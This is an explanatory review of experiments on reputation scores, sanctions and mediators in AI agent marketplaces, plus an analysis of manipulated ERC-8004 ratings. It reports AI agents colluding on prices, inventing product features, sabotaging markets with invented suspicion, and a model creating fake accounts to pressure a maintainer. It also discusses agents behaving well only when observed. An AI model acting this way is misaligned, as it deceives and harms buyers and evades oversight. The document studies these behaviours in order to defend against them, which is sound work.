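*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that goes further in acting on predictions. It first collects evidence. Each agent has a certificate that proves its identity, and the agent signs a record of the prompts it received, its answers, the tools it used and the results. One or more regulators store the full records in an ordinary database. After every 128 records, the system checks the signatures, condenses the batch into a short digital fingerprint and puts the fingerprint on a blockchain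 with restricted membership. If anyone later altered a record, the batch would no longer match its fingerprint.

A signature shows which agent submitted a record, but not that the record is true or complete. Agents that fail to submit records can lose part of their deposit and their right to join later tasks, which discourages gaps.

The regulator's software uses the records to calculate a reputation score from completion, timeliness, contribution of resources and consistency, with more weight on recent behaviour. Separately, it forecasts misconduct with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. The model learns how behaviour normally develops by training to remove random noise that the software adds to records of past behaviour. The software then compares the model's predictions with an agent's actual behaviour and estimates the probability of malicious behaviour.

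If that probability exceeds 0.7, the system raises an alert, restricts the agent's part in upcoming tasks and starts arbitration. A lower threshold would catch subtler attacks but produce more false alarms. Arbitration software checks the signed records for breaches of fixed rules, such as using an unauthorised tool or working outside the assigned task. The blockchain program then records the decision and carries out the penalty, which can include slashing the deposit and revoking permissions.

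A forecast is therefore enough for the agent to lose work, but it loses its deposit because of something it did. This is sensible because a forecast is weaker evidence than past conduct. Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, three in ten agents with a predicted risk of 0.7 would be innocent. A single threshold also wastes information, because an agent with a predicted risk of 0.69 faces no restriction. The forecast could instead trigger closer checks at 0.3 and a value cap at 0.5, with suspension reserved for the highest risks.

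Hu and colleagues tested how well their system detects six types of attack, including planted instructions, impersonation and collusion. All the agents ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On average, the system's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was 15.0% higher than that of R-Judge, which used GPT-4o to judge the records, and 16.6% higher than that of AgentMonitor, a trained detector. These gains are relative, so a 15.0% gain over a score of 0.60 would be a score of 0.69.

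The system was also fast once a batch was full. Half of the batches reached the blockchain in under 174 milliseconds and 99% in under 323. These times don't include the wait for a batch to fill. In a marketplace that produced one record a second, the first record in each batch would wait about two minutes, long enough for an agent to send a contract to a competitor.

Neither test measured whether cutting off suspected agents prevented harm, how much work honest agents lost, or whether penalties led operators to fix their agents. A detector can score well on all six attacks and still be a poor basis for suspensions if real attacks are much rarer than in the test.

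### Controlling who can change the score

A system that automatically restricts agents gives great power to whoever can change their scores. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) addresses this by dividing power. Agents propose and vote on the rules for particular tasks, software carries out the tasks under those rules, and people decide on sanctions. The agents cannot vote on how their own reputations are calculated. Only the system's regulatory agents and the programs that verify completed work can update a score.

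A customer's rating cannot change a reputation directly, so fake customers can't alter a score just by submitting ratings. This gives attackers a reason to target the regulatory agents instead, since corrupting one could help an attacker more than creating a thousand fake customers. Ruan and Zhang assume for now that these agents are trustworthy.

Each agent starts with 500 points out of 1,000, and the system can check whether it still has the minimum of 100. That minimum is very forgiving. If each new result made up a tenth of the score, an agent that failed every job completely would need 16 failures to fall below it. Pay would react sooner, because the system multiplies the reward for each job by

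1 + 0.5 × (reputation − 0.5)

with reputation on a scale from 0 to 1. A job that normally pays $1,000 would pay $900 to an agent with a reputation of 0.3, and $1,150 to one with a reputation of 0.8. Unlike a threshold, this penalty grows smoothly, so no single point decides whether an agent can work. But it does nothing to protect a client who hands a confidential contract to a badly rated agent.

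In urgent cases, the software compares each agent's behaviour with its own past, using two independent measures, and freezes the task if the difference is too large. The freeze is a response to an anomaly, which might be an attack or just the result of a new model. A panel of at least five people then reviews the evidence and decides whether to end the freeze or impose a sanction. Only a person can ban an agent. Penalties apply to the agent's principal, who can lose money or have all of their agents frozen, so replacing one agent with another would not help the principal.

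AgentCity thus imposes temporary freezes on suspicion, but lasting punishment only after people have reviewed the conduct. The weakness is that this review can be slow. The furniture maker needs its translation by the end of the day, and a panel of five may not meet by then.

Ruan and Zhang have planned an experiment with 200 agents over 200 rounds. It would compare a version without rules, one that relies on written instructions, one with enforceable contracts, and the full system with financial incentives and sanctions. They predict that sanctions will become less frequent as principals correct their agents. The experiment would test the restrictions themselves, but it was still in progress when they published the design. Fixed rules will replace the human panel, so the results will not show how quickly or consistently people would decide.

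### Testing the sanctions themselves

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that automatic sanctions can change how AI agents behave. Its system uses a governance graph instead of a reputation score. The graph is a public file that lists an agent's possible states, the events that move it from one state to another, and how it can return to an earlier state. An agent in good standing can receive a warning, then fines, then a suspension. One program looks for violations in public market data, and another applies only the penalties that the file allows and records each decision in a permanent log.

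The experiment simulated a market with two companies and two products. An AI agent ran each company and decided how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents could not talk to each other, but they could still raise their profits if each specialised in a different product. Buyers would then face a near-monopoly for each product instead of two competing suppliers.

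The program looked for signs of this, such as one company dominating a product or both changing their output in the same direction at once. The sanctions worked as follows:

- A warning cost nothing.
- A fine took 35% of a round's profit at first, then 75% and finally 100%, with a minimum of $200.
- A suspension removed the company from the market for a fixed period, such as five rounds.
- Two consecutive rounds of recovery earned a credit that could reduce a fine.

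The system also withheld relief while the market remained too concentrated, so a brief improvement was not enough to regain good standing. It measured concentration by adding the squares of the two companies' market shares, which gives 0.5 for an equal split and 1 for a monopoly. The limit for relief was 0.65, which meant the larger company could hold at most about 77% of the market.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues aimed to choose penalties that would remove the gain from collusion. This happens when the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size is at least as large as the extra profit. If collusion earns a company an extra $400 a round and the chance of a penalty is 50%, the penalty must be at least $800.

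They compared these sanctions with no rules at all and with a written ban on collusion in each agent's instructions. Each condition had 90 runs, which paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and with one another. They rated collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing each market with the outcome expected under competition. A run counted as severe, for example, if concentration was more than 80% above the competitive level.

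| Condition | Average collusion rating | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.1 | 50.0% |
| Written ban only | 3.0 | 44.4% |
| Automatic sanctions | 1.8 | 5.6% |

The sanctions reduced the average rating for all six combinations of models. The written ban had no reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more when it was in place. A marketplace should therefore not expect a code of conduct in an agent's instructions to replace penalties.

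Across the 90 runs, the system mostly used mild penalties, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious behaviour had not lasted long enough. This suggests that a marketplace may be able to change behaviour without removing many agents, although the threat of suspension may have made the milder penalties more effective.

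The experiment cannot separate the effect of the penalties from the effect of the advice that came with them. In every round, the agents under sanctions received a notice with their status and instructions for recovery, such as making both products, while the agents under the written ban received the same fixed text. Regular, specific feedback might have reduced collusion even without fines. A fourth group that received the notices but paid no penalties would have shown how much the fines contributed.

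A marketplace that sends these notices must also decide how much agents should know about the rules. *Institutional AI* publishes its penalties and thresholds so that agents can see how to comply. *Distributional AGI Safety* would hide the details of monitoring so that agents cannot work around them. A marketplace could do both by publishing the rules and penalties but keeping secret which jobs it will inspect. The translation agent's operator would then know that sending a contract to an outside service leads to suspension, but could not follow the rules only on inspected jobs.

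The researchers judged success with some of the same measures that triggered the sanctions, so gaming is a concern. The agents could have learned to make enough of both products to avoid a fine while still keeping prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this. The companies' combined profit fell by 16%, from about $79,800 to $66,800 per run, but fines account for part of that, so it does not show how much buyers gained.

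## Do reputation and sanctions make AI agents behave better in experiments?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used automatic sanctions to reduce collusion between two simulated companies, but their system kept no reputation scores. Other researchers have let AI agents see one another's records, drop partners they distrust, or trade through a neutral third party.

DRF gained accuracy by picking stronger agents for its teams, without having to change their behavior. A harder test is whether an agent that could profit from cheating stops because others will find out. Researchers usually study this with social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by cheating but everyone does better if nobody cheats than if everyone does. In the best known, the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and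 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 points and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player one extra point whatever the other does.

### Showing agents each other's records

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this game and three others on GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own points. When agents played a game only once, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

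In the reputation version, agents met a new partner each round and could see what that partner had done in the last three rounds. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Cooperation can be in an agent's own interest under these conditions. If everyone else cooperates only with partners that have never defected, an agent that always cooperates earns 2 points a round, or 10 over five rounds. An agent that defects at the start earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other four, or 7 in total. But if everyone else always defects, an agent that cooperates earns nothing, so universal defection is also stable and a shared record doesn't guarantee cooperation.

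The table shows how much of the available gain the agents achieved, where 0% means that everyone defected and 100% that everyone cooperated.

| Mechanism | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, showing the partner's recent moves | 32% |
| Reputation, also showing how the partner's own partners had behaved | 23% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 70% |
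| Contracts that attach payments to each move | 80% |

Each combination of models, game and mechanism ran only three times. The two reputation figures are uncertain by about 14 and 10 percentage points, so the difference between them could be due to chance. But both are well below the figures for mediators and contracts.

The agents punished partners for bad records but did not reward them for good ones. They defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Timing may explain part of that difference, because partners without a history appear only at the start of a game. Still, agents have little reason to build a good record if it doesn't lead others to cooperate with them more.

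A similar idea worked much better in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In its main game, one agent can give up a small amount so that another gains a larger one. The two never meet again, so the recipient cannot return the favour, but it can publish a comment about the donor for the whole group to read. The four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models never helped anyone without comments, but helped 69 to 100% of the time with them. Helping rates for four other models rose from 0–36% to 60–99%.

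Some of this success seems to come from using words. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the comments with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the instructions defined 1 as good and 0 as bad. Even then, several models cooperated less than with full comments. A comment can give the reason for an action. If the translation agent refuses to work for a customer that never pays, a list of its moves shows only the refusal, while a comment can add that the refusal was fair. The longer histories in *CoopEval* contained the facts needed to work this out, but the agents had to interpret them.

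Tewolde and colleagues also mixed different models in one population, while Zhu and colleagues tested each model separately. Zhu and colleagues gave future rewards more weight, which makes a good reputation more valuable. Each agent in the Zhu experiment had only four chances to help per run, so the results do not show how long the cooperation would last.

Agents rely less on reputation once they have experience of a partner. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas. The models cooperated 61.9% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 41.5% with partners described as competitive. The partner's conduct mattered far more, as they cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with exploitative ones. The partners followed fixed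 scripts, so the experiment shows how agents use other players' reputations, but not whether concern for their own reputation improves their behaviour.

A more realistic market gives less reason for optimism about ratings. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets where 100 agents bargained, rated one another publicly and could report misconduct. Each of five models took control of 20 agents for seven simulated days. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals that these agents agreed as sellers went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. When the instructions told the agents to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4% and average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33, so exploitation was profitable despite the ratings, at least for a week. The study did not run the same markets without ratings, so the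 ratings may still have prevented some misconduct.

### Ratings and the choice of partners

An agent with access to a record can also use it to decide whom to deal with. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a system built around this choice. After each meeting, an agent rates itself and writes a short assessment of its partner with a score from −1 to 1. It may also gossip about the partner to a third agent, and it decides whether to keep the connection.

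Ren and colleagues ran experiments with 20 GPT-4o mini agents, ten described in their instructions as selfish and ten as altruistic. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join a community energy-saving programme, and traded as investors and fund managers who could break their promises. The researchers ran each version five times and averaged the results from the last five rounds.

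| What agents could do | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Joined the energy programme | Successful investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Rate only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In the energy programme, a public goods game, ratings and gossip together raised participation from 19% to 85%. Most of that increase came from the ratings, which alone raised participation to 81%, while gossip alone raised it only to 29%. About 90% of the gossip was positive, which may have made it a poor source of warnings.

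*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) attributes the same increase to agents' ability to cut links with defectors. The experiment cannot support that explanation, because agents interacted through a network in all four versions. It also cannot show that ratings would work without a choice of partners. An agent's rating could affect both how others treated it and whether they stayed connected to it, and no version paired rated agents at random.

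The ratings did more than help altruists find one another, since 85% participation means that 17 of the 20 agents joined, including at least seven of the ten selfish ones. But the rating instructions listed "pro-sociality" (willingness to help others) among the qualities to assess. Selfish agents had to judge themselves by this standard after each meeting, which could have changed their behaviour even if nobody else had seen the score. A version with private self-ratings would test this.

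The prisoner's dilemma result also held on two other models. With RepuNet, cooperation rose from 10% to 95% on Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### A market with more and more cheats

Ng and Shen's own experiment compares more mechanisms and looks more like a real market. Their 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, bartered three goods. Each agent could produce only one of the goods. It lost 1 point for each unit it produced and earned 3 points for each unit of the other two goods it consumed. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each of the other goods therefore gained 4 points. But a partner could take the goods and deliver nothing in return, and the agents were told that they had no obligation to cooperate.

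The market ran for 200 rounds, and each agent could trade with seven to nine neighbours. Ng and Shen added four agents that always cheated after round 50, four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150. They compared communication alone with seven mechanisms, including these four:

- **Visible score.** Everyone can see each agent's score, which starts at 1. It is the exponential average described earlier, with λ = 0.9, and a low score has no automatic consequence.
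- **Fines and suspensions.** A program looks for four warning signs: cheating in more than 40% of trades over five rounds, cheating the same partner at least three times in five rounds, completing fewer than two trades in five rounds, and producing less than half the normal amount for three rounds in a row. Any of these moves an agent from a warning to fines of 2, 4 and then 6 points, and finally to a three-round suspension. Two clean rounds start to move it back down.
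- **Link-cutting.** Agents can drop neighbours and ask for new ones. They can also see the reputation scores.
- **Mediator.** Two agents can hand a trade to a neutral program, free of charge. If both do so, neither can cheat.

The table shows the average points earned by honest agents, meaning all agents that Ng and Shen did not program to cheat every time.

| Mechanism | No cheats | 4 cheats | 8 cheats | 16 cheats | Total |
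|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1556 |
| Link-cutting | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 | 1352 |
| Fines and suspensions | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 | 1288 |
| Communication alone | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | 1130 |
| Visible score | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 | 1105 |
| Complaints to a court | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 | 685 |

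Each mechanism was run only once, so small differences mean little. Fines and suspensions had no advantage over communication alone in the first 50 rounds, but were 36 points ahead in the last 50. This is consistent with them limiting the damage from cheats. They may also have helped by pushing honest agents to trade, because two of the four warning signs detect inactivity rather than dishonesty.

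Link-cutting was 21 points ahead before any cheats arrived, and its lead grew to 53 points by the end. The early lead could be due to chance or to agents' freedom to find more suitable partners. The later increase is consistent with agents using that freedom to avoid cheats.

### Why a visible score did worse than none

Honest agents earned 9% less with a visible score than with communication alone. Ng and Shen explain why contracts, complaints and paid punishment did badly, but they don't explain this result.

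The shortfall could well be due to chance. About a third of it arose in the first 50 rounds, when the market contained no programmed cheats for the score to expose. The network of neighbours also differed in each run, which could have made trading easier in one than in another.

The score also added little information. Even in the version with only communication, agents could see how often each past partner had cheated them, review their trades from the last five rounds and read public warnings. A shared score is most useful to a customer who knows nothing about a seller, but these agents dealt with the same few neighbours for 200 rounds.

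The starting value may have made the score misleading. If newly added cheats started at 1 like everyone else, they looked better than any established agent with even one bad mark. An agent that cheats every time has a score of 0.9 after one trade and 0.59 after five, and falls below 0.5 only after seven, so several neighbours could lose goods to it before then. Without the score, an agent would have seen only that the newcomer had no history. Starting newcomers at 0.5 and displaying their number of trades would avoid this, but would make the cold start harder.

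A record can also make agents warier without helping them find good partners. In *CoopEval*, for example, agents punished defectors but did little for cooperators. In a market where wealth comes from trade, agents that refuse too many deals end up poorer. Ng and Shen's results cannot separate these explanations. Doing so would require repeated runs with different starting scores, and a version without the agents' own memories.

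### When agents punish each other

The worst mechanism in Ng and Shen's market let an agent spend 1 point to punish another by taking 3 points from it. Everyone would benefit if somebody punished the cheaters, but each agent did better by leaving the punishment to others.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also found that punishment between AI agents did not help. In its public goods game, players contributed tokens to a shared pot and could then pay to punish one another. The option to punish raised humans' contributions in the final round by roughly twelve tokens but slightly lowered those of AI agents. Some models punished generous players more than stingy ones, although the model with 32 billion parameters did the opposite. A marketplace should therefore not assume that its agents will enforce good behaviour if it lets them punish one another.

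### Making an agent notice the penalty

A penalty may fail because an agent does not connect it with its own actions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied this with 30 AI merchants that wrote product listings over five or six rounds. Each experiment used 30 sets of products. The merchants ran on Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. They knew some of a product's real features and could add others to attract buyers. Although they were told to be honest, 43 to 93% of the features they added under pressure to win sales were false, depending on the model and wording.

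The simulated platform could not check these claims. It saw only complaints, some of them mistaken, and lowered a merchant's reputation after each round by

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

- D is the share of buyers who complain.
- τ (tau) is the share of complaints that the platform ignores, set at about 7.5%.
- r is the merchant's current reputation, from 0 to 1.
- λ (lambda) makes the penalty heavier for merchants with good reputations, and is about 3.6.
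- c sets the overall severity.

With c = 1, a merchant loses no reputation if 7% of buyers complain. If 10% complain, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 × 0.025 = 0.115, and one with a reputation of 0.5 loses 2.8 × 0.025 = 0.07. The penalty is larger for trusted merchants because buyers check them less carefully, so each complaint probably represents more false claims. Reputation also recovers a little every round, and merchants with lower reputations sell less.

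The tolerance protected honest merchants from mistaken complaints. Under this rule, they kept all of their sales with the tolerance and 89% without it. They kept 91% under a strong flat penalty and 96% under the beta formula.

The rule also protected buyers by reducing the sales of merchants that lied, but on its own it hardly changed how much they lied. Merchants changed their behaviour only when a fall in reputation also triggered a short note with instructions to look at their reputation and sales and reconsider whatever might have reduced them. The note did not mention honesty. With the penalty, the note and a memory of past notes, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A generic note at the same moments had no such effect.

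Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, since merchants lied freely when there was no penalty and held back when lying reduced their sales. But no group received the specific note only after a fall in score that did not affect its sales. When they showed the note in every round, merchants became honest even in the version where lying had no penalty. The wording of the note may therefore explain much of the change in behavior, with the falling score mainly determining when the note appeared.

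In the successful experiments by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues and by Sarker and colleagues, agents also received advice along with the fines and scores, so it is unclear what caused the improvement. Even so, when a marketplace lowers the translation agent's score, it should also tell the agent which jobs lowered it.

### Information, exclusion or prevention

Preventing cheating worked better than exposing or punishing it. A mediator ranked first in Ng and Shen's market and second in *CoopEval*. In the market, agents sent 57.8% of their trades through the mediator, and no agent cheated in the rest. Honest agents even earned more as the number of cheaters grew.

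Ng and Shen then replaced the programmed cheats with AI agents and tried six sets of instructions for sabotaging the market. The most damaging set told the agents to spread suspicion by citing real trades and inventing motives for them, such as claiming that a partner was saving its best deals for someone else. Victims could verify the trade but not the motive. This tactic reduced honest agents' earnings by 13%, to 1350 points, which was still more than they had earned with communication alone against the simpler cheats.

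Contracts also prevent some cheating, but their results varied between experiments. They were the best mechanism in *CoopEval*, where players voted on one contract and applied it to a simple game. In Ng and Shen's market, agents had to negotiate a separate contract for each deal. The agents completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 with communication alone, and broke 21% of the contracts that came due.

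Mediation also works only for promises that a program can enforce. A mediator could release the furniture maker's payment and the translated contract at the same moment, so neither side could take the other's part and withhold its own. But it could not guarantee that the liability clause was correct. None of these experiments tested whether reputation helps with work whose faults emerge months later.

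There is less evidence on exclusion. Zhu and colleagues added a greedy agent that never helped anyone, and the others gradually stopped helping it. RepuNet's agents also isolated partners with low scores. In both cases, the agents made these decisions themselves. Ng and Shen suspended agents automatically, but for specific conduct rather than for their reputation score. None of these experiments automatically suspended agents when their reputation fell below a threshold, so that central part of the proposal remains largely untested.

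### Do reasoning models respond differently?

Some earlier research suggested that models trained to reason step by step are more selfish. According to Ng and Shen, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models contributed 27 to 63% in public goods games with punishment, while other models contributed 69 to 94%. But the models in such comparisons differ in many ways besides reasoning.

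The fairest test of whether reasoning matters is to run the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Tewolde and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, which defected in single games in both settings. Under the simpler reputation system, it achieved 28% of the possible gain with reasoning on and 20% with it off. With a mediator, it achieved 87% and 85%. Zhu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.1, which never helped anyone when there were no public comments. When comments were added, it helped 100% of the time with reasoning on and 94% with it off. These differences are small compared with the effects of the reputation system, the mediator and the public comments.

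Differences between model generations are larger. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated when defecting paid more, and it often failed to use a mediator when that was in its interest. It achieved 24% of the possible gain with a mediator, while GPT-5.2 achieved 76%. Newer models seem to follow incentives more closely, which makes good rules more effective but also increases the danger from any gaps in the rules.

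Reputation can fail at the end of a relationship, because a good reputation has no value if no more deals will follow. In Zhu and colleagues' games with a known last round, reasoning models mostly refused to help even when others could comment on them. In De Melo and colleagues' experiment, models differed widely in the last of 20 rounds. With generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude 4.6 always cooperated, while Gemini 3's choice depended partly on the partner's reputation. If a customer knows that a job will be the agent's last, the customer should therefore rely more on escrow or a deposit than on the agent's score.

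## How are reputation scores manipulated, and what stops it?

In several of the experiments above, software kept an accurate record of each agent's actions. A marketplace usually has to rely on customer reports instead, and anyone who profits from a score has a reason to tamper with it. The operator of the translation agent would have at least five ways to raise the agent's score without improving its work.

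| Method | What the operator might do | Are the ratings false? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Create fifty customer accounts that praise the translation agent | Yes |
| Mutual praise | Agree with another operator that their agents will rate each other highly | Often |
| False complaints | Report bad work by a competing translator | Yes |
| Easy jobs | Accept menus and turn down contracts | No |
| Good conduct only under observation | Keep documents confidential only when an audit seems likely | No |

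A marketplace can try to filter out false ratings, but filtering doesn't catch an agent that picks easy jobs or behaves well only when observed, because every report in its record may be honest. The manipulator can also be an AI model rather than a human. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model in one of its tests had made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a software project.

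### Ratings on ERC-8004

The best evidence on false ratings of AI agents comes from ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard with public registries for agents' identities and ratings. Xiong and colleagues collected every rating on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from the registries' launch in early 2026 to 13 May, more than 150,000 in all. They set four conditions that a score must meet before anyone can rely on it:

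- **Comparability:** the ratings in an average measure the same thing on the same scale.
- **Robustness:** a few hostile raters cannot move the score as far as they like.
- **Groundedness:** each rating reflects a real dealing that others can verify.
- **Economic soundness:** manipulating the score costs more than it can earn.

The ratings met none of these conditions. They were not comparable because raters can post almost any number under any label. Under the label "review" on Ethereum, half of the values were 4 or lower and a quarter were 86 or higher, which suggests that some raters scored out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 764 ratings exceeded 100, and 730 of those reported an agent's revenue. Mixing scales can lower an agent's average even if nobody is attacking it. If the translation agent has nine ratings of 90 out of 100 and a happy customer posts a 5, meaning 5 out of 5, its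 average drops to 81.5.

Scores for the same agent also differed between blockchains. For 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which left little variation to compare, but on Base they ranged from 40 to 100.

Xiong and colleagues found that almost no rating included proof of payment or a link to a task. Raters might have bought something and left out the evidence, so the researchers also checked whether raters on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The check counted payments to anyone, so the share who had paid the agent they rated could be even lower. Some of the other raters may have used a free service or paid in another way.

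Manipulation was also cheap. The median fee for posting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base, and one top rating could lift the median agent's score to 90 out of 100. On Base, agents with traceable payments had received a median of $0.70, or 259 times the fee for a rating. They may have earned more, because the researchers could not trace every payment. These figures do not show how much extra money a better score would bring, so they do not prove that manipulation pays, but a fake rating on Base would cover its fee if it brought in a third of a cent.

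### Why a plain average fails

ERC-8004's own summary function returns the mean of the ratings that the user selects. Suppose the translation agent has ten ratings with an average of 70, and its operator wants an average of 90. With no limit on the values, a single extra rating x is enough:

(10 × 70 + x) / 11 = 90, so x = 290

The registry accepts numbers up to 10^38 as ratings, so an agent can never collect enough honest ratings to protect its average from a single extreme one. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

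A ceiling of 100 rules out the rating of 290, but the operator can post many ratings of 100 instead. To raise the mean of n ratings from m to a target τ with a ceiling of v, the operator needs

k = n × (τ − m) / (v − τ)

top ratings, rounded up. In this case, k = 10 × 20 / 10 = 20. Twenty fake ratings cost about five cents on Base, and two-thirds of the agent's ratings would then be fake. Most agents need far fewer, because they have so few ratings to begin with. Depending on the blockchain, between 68% and 88% of the agents that Xiong and colleagues analysed could reach 90 with five or fewer.

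Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme values. A median depends on which side of the middle each rating falls, not on how extreme it is. This stops the rating of 290 from distorting the score, but a median is not always harder to manipulate than a mean with a ceiling. The table assumes that all ten honest ratings are exactly 70 and that attackers post the highest or lowest value allowed.

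| Scoring rule | Fake ratings needed to reach 90 | Fake ratings needed to fall to 50 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Mean with no limits | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of ratings from 0 to 100 | 20 | 4 |
| Median | 11 | 10 |

The median protects better against false complaints than the mean with a ceiling does, but worse against self-praise. Once fake ratings outnumber honest ones, they determine the median, so an eleventh rating of 100 would raise it from 85 to 100. A marketplace could publish the lower of the two scores. An operator would then need 20 fake ratings to reach 90, but four false complaints could still bring the agent down to 50. That vulnerability might be acceptable for a search ranking, but not for a rule that suspends agents automatically.

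Xiong and colleagues also recommend typed scales. A public list would give each label a unit, a permitted range and a direction (whether a higher number is better), and the registry would reject values outside the range. Some developers already do part of this. For example, one modified version of ERC-8004 forces every rating into the range from 0 to 100. Typed scales would prevent both the rating of 290 and the confusion between 5 out of 5 and 5 out of 100, but they would not stop fake ratings within the permitted range, such as twenty fake ratings of 100.

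### What a shared funder proves

ERC-8004 prevents an agent's owner and operators from rating it, but the rule applies only to their known addresses, so an operator can get around it by opening a new wallet. Someone has to send that wallet a little cryptocurrency before it can pay its first fee, and the transfer leaves a trace. Xiong and colleagues therefore looked for the account that first funded each rater. If account A funded rater B, and B then funded rater C, they put B and C in the same group. They also joined groups on different blockchains if the same address had funded them.

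| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Raters flagged for a shared funder | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings written by flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged wallets wrote nearly all of the ratings. On Ethereum, most raters were also flagged, but they wrote fewer than half of the ratings, and most rated agents also had feedback from unflagged raters.

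A shared funder does not prove that two raters work together. A crypto exchange may send thousands of unrelated customers their first coins from the same wallet, and a platform may pay the initial fees for everyone who joins. The test leaves out funders that are smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but an exchange's wallet is often an ordinary account. Unless an investigator identifies and excludes such wallets, the test can group honest strangers together. It can also miss an operator who funds each wallet from a different source. The true share of coordinated raters could therefore be lower or higher than the flagged share.

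The raters' behaviour is stronger evidence. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them made no transactions afterwards. Fifty-six of the wallets had made exactly eight other transactions before the ten ratings, a pattern very unlikely to arise by chance among independent customers. The money had passed through a smart contract, so the basic test would not have linked these wallets. Xiong and colleagues found the group by tracing who had operated the contract.

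It is easier to show that wallets coordinated their ratings than to show why. On Ethereum, nine linked wallets wrote 90 ratings of just three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100, which looks like promotion. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked wallets wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, but 73% of the scores were exactly 70, which would be an odd score to choose for promotion. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed it on Base. Some of these raters may have been automated programs that generated activity for another purpose. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether anyone lost money as a result.

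Twenty wallets with one owner provide one opinion, whether or not it is honest, so the owner's motive may not matter much to a customer. Counting each group of linked wallets as a single rater would make sense instead of deleting its ratings. If the group turned out to be twenty strangers who used the same exchange, their views would still have some influence.

### Making false ratings more expensive

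If every rating required proof of purchase, most of Base's raters could not have taken part. The requirement works best against false complaints. A competitor that wanted to lower the translation agent's mean from 70 to 50 would need four ratings of zero, and therefore four purchases at $50 each. The translation agent would keep that $200 unless the competitor could get a refund.

The rule does much less to stop operators from praising their own agents, because they would be paying themselves. Twenty fake purchases at $50 each look like $1,000 of business, but if the marketplace charges a 2% fee, they cost the operator only $20. Xiong and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters that have paid more. An operator buying from itself would still lose only the fee, so it could get the influence of a $5,000 customer for $100.

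Current payment systems also make it hard to link a purchase to a rating. On Base, 669 ratings included the reference number of an x402 payment. In all but one case, the money went to the same escrow contract, and the payment did not identify the job. A usable receipt would have to name the customer, the agent and the job.

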